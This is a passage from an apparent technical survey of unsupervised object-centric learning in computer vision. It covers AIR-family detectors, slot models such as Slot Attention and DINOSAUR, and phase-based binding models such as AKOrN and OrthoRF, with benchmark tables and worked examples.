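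A harder test was to train on up to two digits and then show three. This is compositional generalisation in a very simple form, and a model with a separate code for each object ought to be good at it. AIR was almost unable to get the count right. Eslami and colleagues suspect that its recurrent network had learned never to expect more than two digits. They also built DAIR, a variant whose network receives the difference between the image and the drawing so far, in place of the image. If a third digit is still missing from the drawing, it stands out in the difference just as a first or second one would. The lower bound $\mathcal{L}$ for the three models, where higher is better, was:

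| Model | Up to 2 digits, as in training | 3 digits |
|---|---|---|
| DRAW | 637 | 406 |
| AIR | 620 | 316 |
| DAIR | 611 | 424 |

DRAW did best on familiar images. It also beat AIR on images of three digits, but did so by redrawing two of the digits and leaving one out. So AIR's separate codes did not produce the generalisation expected from the argument for objects. The part of the network that computes the codes also has to process a new object in the same way as the old ones, and DAIR's design made that much easier.

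### Following objects through video

AIR processes each image independently, so it tends to report a single object when one digit passes in front of another. SQAIR, built by Kosiorek and colleagues, processes each video frame in two phases. The propagation phase takes each object from the previous frame and either updates its pose and appearance or drops it. The discovery phase then searches for new objects as AIR does, but it also uses a summary of the objects carried over so that it does not find them again.

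On ten-frame videos of up to two moving digits, SQAIR counted the digits correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for AIR using the same kind of network. A classifier that predicted the digits' sum from each model's codes was 99.98% accurate with SQAIR and 86.4% accurate with AIR. Most of the gap probably comes from digits that overlap or are partly out of view, since AIR counted stationary, separate digits almost perfectly in Wang and colleagues' test.

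Kosiorek and colleagues also tried SQAIR on recordings of pedestrians from fixed security cameras. They first removed the background with standard software because SQAIR cannot model it. SQAIR counted the pedestrians correctly only 57% of the time. The researchers attributed some of the errors to the background removal and expected more training data to help. SQAIR processes objects one by one, so it takes longer on frames that contain more objects.

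### From a sequence to a grid

AIR has trouble with crowded images because its recurrent network must learn to visit a different object at every step. It learns this quickly with two steps but may not with nine. Crawford and Pineau (2019), in *Spatially Invariant Unsupervised Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the sequence with a grid. In their model, SPAIR, each grid cell can detect at most one nearby object, and the model represents the object's position relative to the cell and its size relative to a fixed reference size. An extra depth value determines which object is in front when two overlap. The same convolutional network processes every cell, so what it learns about digits in one corner applies across the image.

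The SPAIR paper compared SPAIR with AIR on 48-by-48 images containing one to nine small digits. SPAIR located the digits far more accurately in crowded images, even though AIR was told how many there were. SPAIR was also trained on small crops of larger images and then tested on whole images with up to 20 digits. Its accuracy fell only gradually as the number of digits rose, even well beyond the numbers in training, though a version trained on one to five digits did worse when many were packed together. SPAIR can generalise in this way, which AIR failed to do at three digits, because it shares one detector across locations in the image.

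Another test used a simplified version of the card game SET, in which a classifier must tell whether any three of seven cards form a valid combination. The classifier reached 57.9% accuracy with SPAIR's objects and 50.1%, which is chance, with an ordinary convolutional network's features. It did no better with the true bounding boxes (57.7%), so finding the cards was no longer the difficulty, but the classifier still hardly learned the game.

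SPAIR visits its cells row by row and passes each cell the objects found in neighbouring ones. When Crawford and Pineau removed these connections, performance dropped badly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *SPACE* that a model doesn't need them, because two objects cannot be in the same place and so neighbouring cells should rarely compete for the same object. Their model, also called SPACE, processes all cells at the same time.

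On synthetic 3D rooms with 18 to 24 objects, SPACE's average precision was 0.893 and SPAIR's was 0.907, where a box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. SPACE's counting error rate was higher, at 4.5% against 3.6% in these rooms and 4.0% against 2.1% in rooms with four to eight objects. However, SPACE's training time per step hardly grows with the number of cells. A grid model can therefore do without the connections with a small loss of accuracy, although SPAIR as originally designed could not.

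### Giving the background its own model

AIR draws its digits on black. SPAIR uses a plain colour. A game such as River Raid, with a winding river that scrolls past, needs more than that, and SPACE gives the background a model of its own. It treats each pixel as a mixture:

$$p(x\mid z)=\alpha\,p(x\mid z^{\text{fg}})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,p(x\mid z^{\text{bg}}_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the pixel that belongs to foreground objects, which the model computes from their masks. The $K$ background components divide the rest, with shares $\pi_k$ that add up to 1. Each component covers the whole image and can take any shape, so one can represent the river while the grid picks out the boats and planes.

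Lin and colleagues trained a single SPACE model on ten Atari games. They had no ground-truth bounding boxes for the games, so they showed selected frames in which the model separated the objects cleanly from complicated backgrounds. When Delfosse and colleagues later labelled the objects in eight games, SPACE's average F-score was 38%.

These models don't separate foreground from background according to what matters in a game. The key in Montezuma's Revenge never moves, but the player has to fetch it. SPACE tends to detect it as an object, while SPAIR tends to leave it in the background. Lin and colleagues attribute SPACE's detection of the key partly to the decoder they chose for the background, which is too weak to draw such details well. With a better background decoder, SPACE might therefore leave the key out of its list of objects, and an agent that reads only that list would miss it.

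### Crowds in motion

In *SCALOR*, Jiang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2019) combined SQAIR's propagation and discovery with a parallel grid and a background model. This created a new problem they call propagation collapse. If the reconstruction is good, the lower bound is equally high whether the model rediscovers an object or follows it from the previous frame. Following is harder because the model has to match each object with the right one among many. Training therefore pushed the model towards rediscovering every object in every frame, so no object kept its identity. A list of objects without lasting identities would be of little use for a goal like touching every ice floe in Frostbite once.

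Their main remedy is a rejection rule. The model first carries over the known objects, and then every grid cell proposes a new one. The model discards any proposal whose mask overlaps too much with that of a carried-over object. A second remedy restricts the search for each known object to the area around its last position. In tests with 6 to 36 moving shapes, the model without either remedy carried over about 30% of objects early in training, and this share kept falling. The share rose to 95% with the local search alone and approached 100% with the rejection rule.

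SCALOR could track objects in scenes with about 90 visible at once, while earlier models had managed only a few. Its 8-by-8 grid can find at most 64 objects in the first frame, so it picks up the others in later frames. Jiang and colleagues also applied it to security footage of crowds in Grand Central Station. It followed individual pedestrians in their examples, but they had no ground-truth tracks to score it against. It fit the footage slightly worse than a plain sequential model without object representations (a negative log-likelihood of 28.30 against 27.59, where lower is better). When SCALOR generated future frames, the pedestrians moved plausibly but their shapes drifted.

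Crawford and Pineau independently developed a similar tracker in *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (2019). *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) added the agent's actions to SCALOR's inputs and used SCALOR to supply object representations to a goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agent.

### Boxes, sizes and textures

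Every model in the family uses rectangular windows to find foreground objects. These windows suit digits, aliens and distant pedestrians, but not a river, a maze wall or anything else that is long, branching or spread across the screen. SPAIR, when trained on small patches of Space Invaders, found the aliens but also classified the strip of ground along the bottom as foreground objects. SPACE's background components can take any shape, but they lack the explicit position and size that make the foreground codes so convenient for an agent.

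One advantage of a window over a free-form mask is that it confines an object to one area of the image. *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* mentions a mask-based model that put all 36 aliens of Space Invaders into a single object.

The designers also have to specify the rough size of objects in advance. Lin and colleagues report that the model covers a large object with several boxes if the expected size is too small, and can miss small objects if the expected size is too large. A game with a large paddle and a tiny ball therefore has no single right setting. To discourage splitting, Lin and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for masks that touch the edge of their window, since a box that covers only part of an object cuts through it. The penalty also made the boxes looser, so they switched it off once the model had settled.

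Textured backgrounds can lead these models to find false objects. If the background model blurs a patch of gravel or leaves, the error there can easily exceed 17 nats, and adding an object that redraws the patch then raises the lower bound. The bound has no term for whether the patch is a real object. A more powerful background model would remove these false objects, but it could also absorb real ones, as with the key. Eslami and colleagues listed the reconstruction loss among the unsolved difficulties, and Lin and colleagues left natural images to future work.

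### What took their place

Researchers now mostly use slot models, which drop the window, the expected size and the explicit pose, and let the slots compete for regions of any shape. For photographs, they also stopped relying on raw pixels. DINOSAUR, for example, reconstructs the features of a large pretrained network, which vary much less with texture than colours do. Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli describe the same shift across object discovery, towards vision transformers pretrained on large collections of unlabelled images.

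The replacement has been less clear in video games. Delfosse and colleagues found that plain Slot Attention did even worse than SPACE on Atari frames, and they suggest that SPACE's grid and its prior on object size may explain the difference.

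## How do slot models divide an image among competing codes?

Slot models divide each pixel among a fixed number of slots, in shares that add up to 1. Two models from 2019, MONet and IODINE, worked out these shares well on simple scenes, and Slot Attention did so with much less computation a year later.

### Peeling masks off, or refining them together

Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, took the image apart one mask at a time. Their model keeps a map called the scope, $s$, which records how much of each pixel is still unexplained and starts at 1 everywhere. At step $k$ an attention network looks at the image and the scope, and outputs a fraction $\alpha_k$ for each pixel. The new mask and the remaining scope are

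$$m_k = s_{k-1}\,\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = s_{k-1}(1-\alpha_k).$$

The last mask takes whatever is left of each pixel. If a pixel has $\alpha_1=0.9$ and $\alpha_2=0.5$, the three masks get 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 of it. A single encoder and decoder then process each masked region in turn, so every region gets a code in the same format. After training on rooms with up to three objects, MONet could segment a room with six when it ran for more steps.

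*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduced IODINE, which updates all its slots at the same time. It starts with a rough guess for every slot, draws the image those guesses imply, feeds the errors to a network that corrects each slot, and repeats the process. Once one slot accounts for a cylinder, drawing it in a second slot does not improve the image. In one example, two slots started on the same large cylinder but settled on different objects. Because the guesses involve random sampling, IODINE can divide an ambiguous arrangement of Tetris-like blocks in different valid ways on different runs.

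This repeated redrawing takes a lot of computation. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* reports that IODINE takes about seven days to train on eight graphics processors, compared with about 24 hours for Slot Attention.

### Slot Attention, step by step

Slot Attention finds its slots without drawing anything along the way. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and adds information about position. With "pixel" standing for one location in this grid, the procedure is:

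1. **Start.** Draw $K$ slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns.
2. **Match.** Learned linear maps turn each pixel $i$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and each slot $j$ into a query $q_j$. Their match score is $M_{ij}=k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of these vectors.
3. **Compete.** Apply a softmax over the slots, separately for each pixel: $A_{ij}=e^{M_{ij}}/\sum_l e^{M_{il}}$. A slot can gain a larger share of a pixel only if other slots lose some of theirs.
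4. **Average.** Divide each slot's shares by their total, $W_{ij}=A_{ij}/\sum_l A_{lj}$, and use the results as weights in an average of the values, $u_j=\sum_i W_{ij}v_i$.
5. **Update.** A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends old information with new, combines $u_j$ with the previous slot. An optional further network adjusts the result.
6. **Repeat** from step 2, for three rounds in training.

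Here is one round with two slots and three pixels, two red and one blue.

| Pixel | Match scores | Slot 1's share | Slot 2's share | Slot 1's weight | Slot 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 2, red | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 3, blue | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

The share 0.88 is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$. Slot 1's shares add up to 1.88, so a share of 0.88 becomes a weight of $0.88/1.88=0.47$. If a red pixel has the value (1, 0) and a blue one (0, 1), slot 1 receives the average (0.94, 0.06) and slot 2 receives (0.21, 0.79).

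Later rounds can be calculated by hand if these averages directly replace the slots and each match score is four times the dot product of slot and pixel value. With this scoring, the scores in the table correspond to slots that started at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Slot 1's share of each red pixel rises to 0.95 in the second round and 0.97 in the third.

Competition doesn't change the weights in this first round. Ordinary attention, which applies the softmax over the pixels separately for each slot, would give the same ones. The two methods differ when both slots prefer the same pixels. Suppose the scores are (2, 1) for each red pixel and (0, 0) for the blue one. Slot 2 matches the red pixels better than the blue one, but slot 1 matches them better still. Under ordinary attention, slot 2's weights would be 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and both slots would describe the red pixels. In Slot Attention they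 are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so slot 2 moves towards the blue pixel, where slot 1 competes less strongly. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* that segmentation became much worse when they switched to a softmax over pixels.

The random start also matters, because two identical slots would get equal scores, take equal shares, receive the same update and therefore stay identical.

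The procedure resembles soft k-means, an algorithm that can split each point among several clusters and then moves each cluster's centre to the average of its points. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned maps and the learned update to get a version of soft k-means, FG-ARI on simple 3D scenes fell from 98.8% to 75.5%.

After the last round, the decoder copies each slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds the coordinates, and outputs a colour $\hat{x}_k$ and a mask value at each position. A softmax over the slots turns the mask values into shares $m_k$, and the final image is $\hat{x}=\sum_k m_k\hat{x}_k$.

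### What makes the slots settle on objects?

The method works almost perfectly on scenes of plain shapes. The scores below are FG-ARI in percent, averaged over repeated training runs. The "fixed-order slots" comparison model replaces Slot Attention with an ordinary network that outputs the slots in a set order.

| Model | CLEVR6 (3D scenes, up to six objects) | Multi-dSprites (flat coloured shapes) | Tetrominoes (Tetris-like pieces) |
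|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| Fixed-order slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Slot Attention's score of 99.5 excludes one run in five, in which the model divided the image into stripes. That failure is possible because nothing in the procedure refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues write that it "does not know about objects per-se". The slots represent separate objects only when that makes the image easier to reconstruct.

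Representing one object per slot is easier partly because each slot has limited capacity. The objects in CLEVR6 come in eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 kinds. A decoder that draws one object per slot has to learn these 96 kinds, while one that draws two per slot has to learn more than four thousand pairs. All slots share a decoder, so what it learns about drawing a cube in one slot helps it draw cubes in the others.

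Burgess and colleagues tested this reasoning by giving MONet's encoder and decoder ready-made masks. With the true masks for the floor, the walls, the sky and each object, reconstruction error was much lower than with one mask covering the whole scene. With masks from a different scene, which had realistic shapes but were in the wrong places, the error was higher than with a single mask. The advantage therefore came from dividing the image along its real boundaries. The loss favours the right division once the model has it, but training does not always find it, as the striped run shows.

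Symmetry between slots also helps divide the image. All slots start from the same distribution and go through the same networks, so none can specialise in, say, the left side of the screen or red objects. Fixed-order slots lack this symmetry, which probably explains much of their low score. Symmetry also allows users to add slots after training. Slot Attention, trained with seven slots on scenes of at most six objects, still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when given eleven slots, whereas AIR had failed when the number of digits in an image rose from two to three.

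However, the model needs enough slots during training. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE with three or five slots on scenes of up to six objects, it had to pack several objects into one slot. The codes became mixed, and adding slots later did not fix them.

### Why copying pixels fails on photographs

An object of one plain colour takes little information to describe, but a textured object takes more. Suppose that a slot could store only one shade, and that a photograph shows a zebra, half of it black (0) and half white (1). If one slot covers the whole animal, the best shade is mid-grey, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel. If one slot covers the black stripes and another covers the white ones, the error is zero. The white slot can also cover a white cloud without adding any error. Real slots store more than one shade, but photographs contain far more detail than they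 can hold, so grouping by colour remains an easy way to reduce the error.

When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE, an early slot model, on photographs from ImageNet, it divided them mostly into regions of similar colour. On textured images of handwritten digits, it modelled the background and mostly missed the digits.

A better encoder does not solve the problem. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports training Slot Attention on top of a large pretrained vision transformer, still with pixels as the target. The masks were stripes, even though the encoder's features contained a lot of information about what was in the picture.

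### Stronger decoders

One fix is to have the decoder do more of the reconstruction. The usual decoder renders each slot without access to the rest of the image, and *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) points out that this forces the slots to store absolute positions. A decoder with access to context could fill in textures such as fur or gravel itself, leaving the slots to record what is there.

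SLATE first trains a separate network to turn the image into a grid of tokens, each chosen from a learned list of small visual patterns. Slot Attention extracts the slots, and a transformer then predicts the tokens one by one:

$$p(\text{tokens}\mid\text{slots})=\prod_{n} p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1},\text{slots}).$$

Because the decoder also uses the tokens it has already produced, it can continue a texture without help from the slots, but it may then rely on them less. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that SLATE began to group regions of photographs by meaning, though inconsistently, and that its training had to be stopped early because with more training it performed as poorly as Slot Attention.

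Slot diffusion models, such as SlotDiffusion and LSD (both 2023), use a decoder that removes noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, or to a compressed version of it, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the slots $S$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,S)\rVert^2.$$

The network produces an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise a little at a time. The images are much sharper than those made by adding up one simple drawing per slot, and users can compose new scenes by combining slots from different images.

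### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

DINOSAUR changes the target. It takes a vision transformer that earlier researchers had trained on unlabelled photographs by a method called DINO, freezes it, and records its feature vector $h_i$ for each patch of the image. The slots must then reproduce these features:

$$L=\sum_i\lVert \hat{h}_i-h_i\rVert^2.$$

Patches from one zebra have similar features whether they are mostly black or mostly white, so one slot can reproduce them all. Adding the cloud to that slot would now raise the error.

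The reconstruction target appears to matter more than the encoder. DINOSAUR performed about equally well when a convolutional network trained from scratch supplied the inputs to Slot Attention, as long as the slots were still trained to reconstruct DINO's features. Features from three other pretraining methods also worked. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, FG-ARI was between 37.7% and 40.9% for all four pretraining methods. DINOSAUR needs no labels, but it benefits from what the pretrained network learned from a much larger collection of images.

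Part of DINOSAUR's success also comes from the DINO features alone. K-means clustering of these features, without slots, did better than Slot Attention or SLATE on both synthetic scenes and photographs, though DINOSAUR did better still.

The decoder affects what counts as one object. DINOSAUR can use a simple decoder that handles each slot separately, or a transformer that predicts features in sequence, like SLATE's. The DINOSAUR paper computes mBO on photographs in two ways, using either a separate true mask for each object or a single mask for everything of the same class.

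| Data and decoder | mBO, individual objects | mBO, classes |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, simple | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, transformer | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| COCO, simple | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| COCO, transformer | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer decoder's masks fit better by both measures, but the improvement is larger for classes because the transformer tends to put similar things, such as two people, into the same slot. The simple decoder is better at separating them. An agent that has to pick up one of two identical keys would need that separation more than it would need better-fitting masks.

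### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The table gives mBO for individual objects, in percent, using published scores for still images collected in *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026). Many PASCAL VOC photographs show a single large object, while COCO photographs often contain dozens of objects. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Conference year | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
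|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 2020 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| SLATE | 2022 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
| DINOSAUR | 2023 | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| SlotDiffusion | 2023 | 50.4 | 31.0 |
| SPOT | 2024 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| GLASS | 2025 | 58.9 | 40.8 |
| SPOT-M | 2026 | 51.3 | 34.8 |
| QASA | 2026 | 49.7 | 36.7 |

GLASS leads by a wide margin, but it guides its slots with automatically generated captions and so relies on models trained with text. Among the models that don't use captions, SPOT-M is the best on PASCAL VOC and QASA is the best on COCO. Chatzisavvas and colleagues raised GLASS's COCO score to 41.8 by merging overlapping slots. Even at that score, the slots are far from a reliable list of objects, because two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.418 each cover only about 59% of the other.

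### Split objects and a fixed number of slots

The user has to choose the number of slots before training, and choosing too many leads to split objects. Penalizing the number of active slots does not easily fix this, because according to *RICOLA* (2026) the penalty can conflict with the reconstruction loss and produce degenerate groupings.

The merging method of Chatzisavvas and colleagues starts with plenty of slots and combines those that share the same pixels. If $p_n$ and $q_n$ are two slots' shares of patch $n$, their overlap is

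$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n(p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}.$$

The method merges the two slots that overlap most into a weighted average, then repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. On PASCAL VOC, this raised DINOSAUR's mBO for individual objects from 44.0 to 47.8 and its class score from 51.2 to 55.3. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them left the class score at about 51.2, so the improvement depended on combining the slots' contents, not just on having fewer slots.

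The rule can fail to merge two slots that cover different parts of the same object. Two slots that each take half of every patch on a car have an overlap of 1/3, but if one takes the whole front and the other the whole back, the overlap is zero and the rule leaves the car in two pieces. The method may also wrongly merge neighbouring objects of the same kind, because their DINO features can be very similar.

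On COCO, merging raised DINOSAUR's score only from 32.3 to 32.9. The model had eight slots for an average of 7.7 objects plus the background, and it merged fewer than one pair of slots per image, so extra slots were evidently not the main problem. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) instead adds slots gradually during training and reports less splitting on COCO. QASA adjusts the number of slots to each image.

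Merging also shows how misleading FG-ARI can be. On synthetic scenes with many objects, merging doubled DINOSAUR's FG-ARI from 32 to 64. Chatzisavvas and colleagues left FG-ARI out of their main comparisons because it favours models that lump objects together.

### Parts and wholes

Choosing the right number of slots would not settle whether they should represent whole objects or their parts. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to represent both. Their top-down model finds objects first, then runs Slot Attention again inside each object's mask to find parts. Their bottom-up model finds parts first, then groups the part slots into objects. Both models must reconstruct the pretrained features at each level.

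Both models located only about 2% of the parts that human annotators had marked. When a model located both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly more than 96% of the time. But the models located both for fewer than 1% of the annotated parts, so the high accuracy is little evidence of how well they would link the rest.

The part slots were still of some use. A language model given the top-down model's 28 part slots answered 48.6% of questions about images correctly, compared with 47.5% when given seven ordinary DINOSAUR slots. Most of this difference may come from having more slots, because DINOSAUR with 35 slots and no hierarchy reached 48.1%. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues think still images may contain too little information to determine the right parts, and suggest adding cues such as motion, language or task feedback.

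### What a slot leaves out

In the same test, the pretrained network's patch features, without any grouping, reached 49.3%. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) connected four slot models to several language models and found a larger gap. On a test of locating an object described in words, patch features scored 65.5% and the best slot model, FT-DINO, scored 43.9% with the same language model.

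Too few slots could explain this, so they increased FT-DINO's slots from seven to 64 and then 144, but the scores soon levelled off. They also replaced each slot's vector with the average of the pretrained features inside that slot's mask, which kept the division of the image but skipped the slot's own encoding. With 144 regions, a simple probe classified objects correctly 77.7% of the time from the averages and 68.9% from the slots. On MME, a broad test of questions about images, the slots scored 1,453, the averages 1,600 and the full set of patches 1,661.

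FT-DINO therefore loses more information by encoding its regions than by dividing the image into them. Dev and colleagues conclude that the loss is intrinsic to slot encoding, but their results for DINOSAUR do not fit that conclusion well. With seven slots, the probe was 62.8% accurate whether it used the slots or the averages.

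## Can features be bound into objects without slots?

Slots solve the binding problem by storing the features of each object in the same vector. A smaller line of research keeps all features in one shared set of units and tags each feature, so that features with matching tags belong to the same object. There is also evidence that large vision transformers learn which parts of an image belong together without being designed to.

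### Strength and phase

The idea of tags comes from neuroscience. According to the temporal correlation hypothesis, a neuron's firing rate signals whether a feature is present, and the timing of its firing relative to other neurons signals which features go with it. Neuroscientists still debate how much the brain relies on this. An artificial network can imitate it with complex numbers, so that each unit outputs

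$$z = m\,e^{i\varphi},$$

where the magnitude $m$ is the strength of the feature and the angle $\varphi$, the phase, is its tag.

For a red square and a blue circle, the units for "red" and "square" could have phase 0°, and those for "blue" and "circle" phase 180°. If every unit has strength 1, a later unit that adds "red" and "square" gets $1+1=2$, while one that adds "red" and "circle" gets $1+(-1)=0$ because their phases cancel. If two units were 90° apart, their sum would be $1+i$, which has a strength of about 1.41 and a phase halfway between theirs. A blue square and a red circle would produce the same four strengths but pair the phases differently, so the two scenes have different codes.

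*Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) builds this into an ordinary encoder and decoder. Every pixel starts at phase zero, and each layer can learn to shift phases. The reconstruction loss compares only the output strengths with the image, so it doesn't measure phases directly. But parts of the same object help to predict one another, and the reconstruction gets worse if their signals cancel, so training tends to bring them into phase.

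Simple addition has the drawback that an out-of-phase input also weakens the features it doesn't belong with. The model therefore averages the strength of the sum with the sum of the strengths. Suppose a unit receives an input of strength 2 and another of strength 1, both with weight 1:

| Phase difference | Strength of the sum | Sum of the strengths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 3 |
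| 90° | 2.24 | 3 | 2.62 |
| 180° | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row the result is 2, as if the weaker input were absent. After training, k-means clustering sorts the pixels into objects by phase.

The complex-valued model trained 10 to 100 times faster than Slot Attention. On greyscale images of a handwritten digit beside a geometric shape, it reached an FG-ARI of 97%, against 9% for Slot Attention. This test put Slot Attention at a disadvantage, because Slot Attention performs poorly on greyscale images and the digits were larger than the area each of its encoder features covers. The complex-valued model could represent at most three objects at once.

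### From grey shapes to coloured scenes

Later models extended the idea to the coloured scenes on which slot models do very well. The table gives FG-ARI in percent. The AKOrN scores come from the paper that introduced it, and *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues, 2024) collects the rest.

| Model | Main change | Tetrominoes | Multi-dSprites | CLEVR6 |
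|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder (2022) | Phases as tags | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| CAE++ (2023) | Different decoder | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| CtCAE (2023) | Contrastive loss on phases | 84 | 56 | 54 |
| Rotating Features (2023) | More than two dimensions | 42 | 84 | 65 |
| SynCx (2024) | Complex weights, repeated passes | 89 | 82 | 59 |
| AKOrN (2024) | Coupled oscillators | 89 | 78 | 91 |
| Slot Attention (2020) | For comparison | 99 | 91 | 99 |

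*Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAE++ and CtCAE. On Tetrominoes, the original model could not reconstruct the images properly, and a few changes to its decoder produced most of the improvement. The contrastive loss then doubled the score on CLEVR6. For each randomly chosen location in an image, the loss uses the strengths to find one location that looks similar and several that look different. It pulls the phases of the similar pair together and pushes the others apart. Because it compares locations by appearance, it does little to separate the phases of two identical objects.

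Rotating Features replaces each complex number with a vector of $n$ numbers, whose length is the feature's strength and whose direction is its tag. This leaves more room for distinct tags, because $n$ dimensions have $n$ perpendicular directions and a plane has only two. On images of four overlapping shapes, the model's FG-ARI was 67% with two dimensions and 99% with eight. But it relies heavily on colour and tends to merge objects of the same colour. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained it on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, its score fell from 65% to 22%, while the score of their own model, SynCx, fell only from 59% to 45%.

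SynCx makes the weights complex as well. A complex weight rotates its input, so a unit can respond most strongly to features in a particular phase relationship. For example, with weights $1$ and $-i$, inputs at 0° and 90° add up to $1+(-i)(i)=2$, while two inputs at 0° give a strength of only 1.41. Such a unit could detect boundaries between objects.

The model also runs several times on each image, starting from random phases and feeding the phases from each pass into the next. This helps because a small patch can be ambiguous. A horizontal bar meeting a vertical one could be part of a letter T or the place where one square passes behind another, and the two can be distinguished only from the surrounding image. On Multi-dSprites, one pass gave 57%, two gave 81% and three gave 82%.

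Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also removed the bottleneck that forces SynCx to compress the image. On Tetrominoes, reconstruction became far more accurate, but FG-ARI fell from 89% to 10%. The model can evidently reconstruct an image accurately without phases that follow objects. As with slots, limited capacity is part of the reason grouping by object is useful.

### Oscillators that fall into step

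AKOrN, from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, starts from a model that physicists use for things that synchronise, such as flashing fireflies. In that model, each oscillator $i$ has a phase $\theta_i$ that changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is oscillator $i$'s own speed. A positive $J_{ij}$ pulls oscillators $i$ and $j$ into phase, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite phases. AKOrN replaces the phases with vectors of length 1, learns the connections, and adds a term that ties each oscillator to the image. It learns to give similar codes to two altered copies of one image and different codes to different images, without reconstructing anything. Clustering its output then yields the objects.

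On ClevrTex, whose objects and backgrounds have realistic textures, replacing the oscillator update with an ordinary one reduced FG-ARI from 80.5% to 66.2%. A network that repeats standard self-attention was a stronger baseline, reaching 76.3%. Oscillators improved on it by about four points in FG-ARI and six in mBO. The best oscillator score, 88.5% FG-ARI, came from a larger model that also combined outputs from slightly shifted copies of each image. Slot Attention scored 62.4%, and a later slot model, ISA-TS, scored 92.9%.

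AKOrN was the first model of this kind to work on photographs without using features from another network. Its mBO for individual objects was 52.0 on PASCAL VOC and 31.3 on COCO, compared with 47.2 and 29.4 for clustered DINO features given the same shifting treatment. The slot model SPOT scored lower on PASCAL VOC and higher on COCO. These comparisons are rough because Miyato and colleagues describe an mBO averaged over predicted clusters rather than true objects. Rotating Features had reached only 40.7 on PASCAL VOC, even with DINO features as input.

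Phases can in principle represent any number of objects, which was one reason to prefer them to slots. However, the step that reads out the objects usually fixes their number in advance. Miyato and colleagues set the clustering step to find four groups in each PASCAL VOC image and seven in each COCO image.

Unlike the original scheme, AKOrN cannot use a single oscillator to record whether a feature is present, because its vectors all have length 1. Miyato and colleagues expect this to hurt performance on tasks that need memory. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, propose a theoretical remedy that couples oscillators to ordinary units, which would represent a feature's strength. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) returns to spiking neurons and demonstrates synchrony on two artificial scenes,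 one with separate squares and one with nested shapes.

### Tags that turn into slots

*OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026), the newest model in this line, removes the clustering step from Rotating Features. A softmax makes the $n$ dimensions of each feature compete, and an extra loss penalises overlap between what different dimensions encode. Each object then ends up in its own dimension, and a threshold gives its mask. Both changes were needed to reach an FG-ARI of nearly 100% on the four-shape images with $n=5$, where the loss alone gave 85% and the softmax alone 63%.

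OrthoRF's masks can include parts of an object hidden behind another. Scored against complete shapes, OrthoRF reached an mBO of 98%, compared with 80% for Rotating Features. Touska and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the read-out, because thresholds can assign a pixel to several objects, whereas k-means assigns it to only one. On images with two to four shapes, OrthoRF's FG-ARI was 83%, compared with 74% for Rotating Features and 71% for AKOrN. OrthoRF has not yet been tested on colour scenes, realistic images or video.

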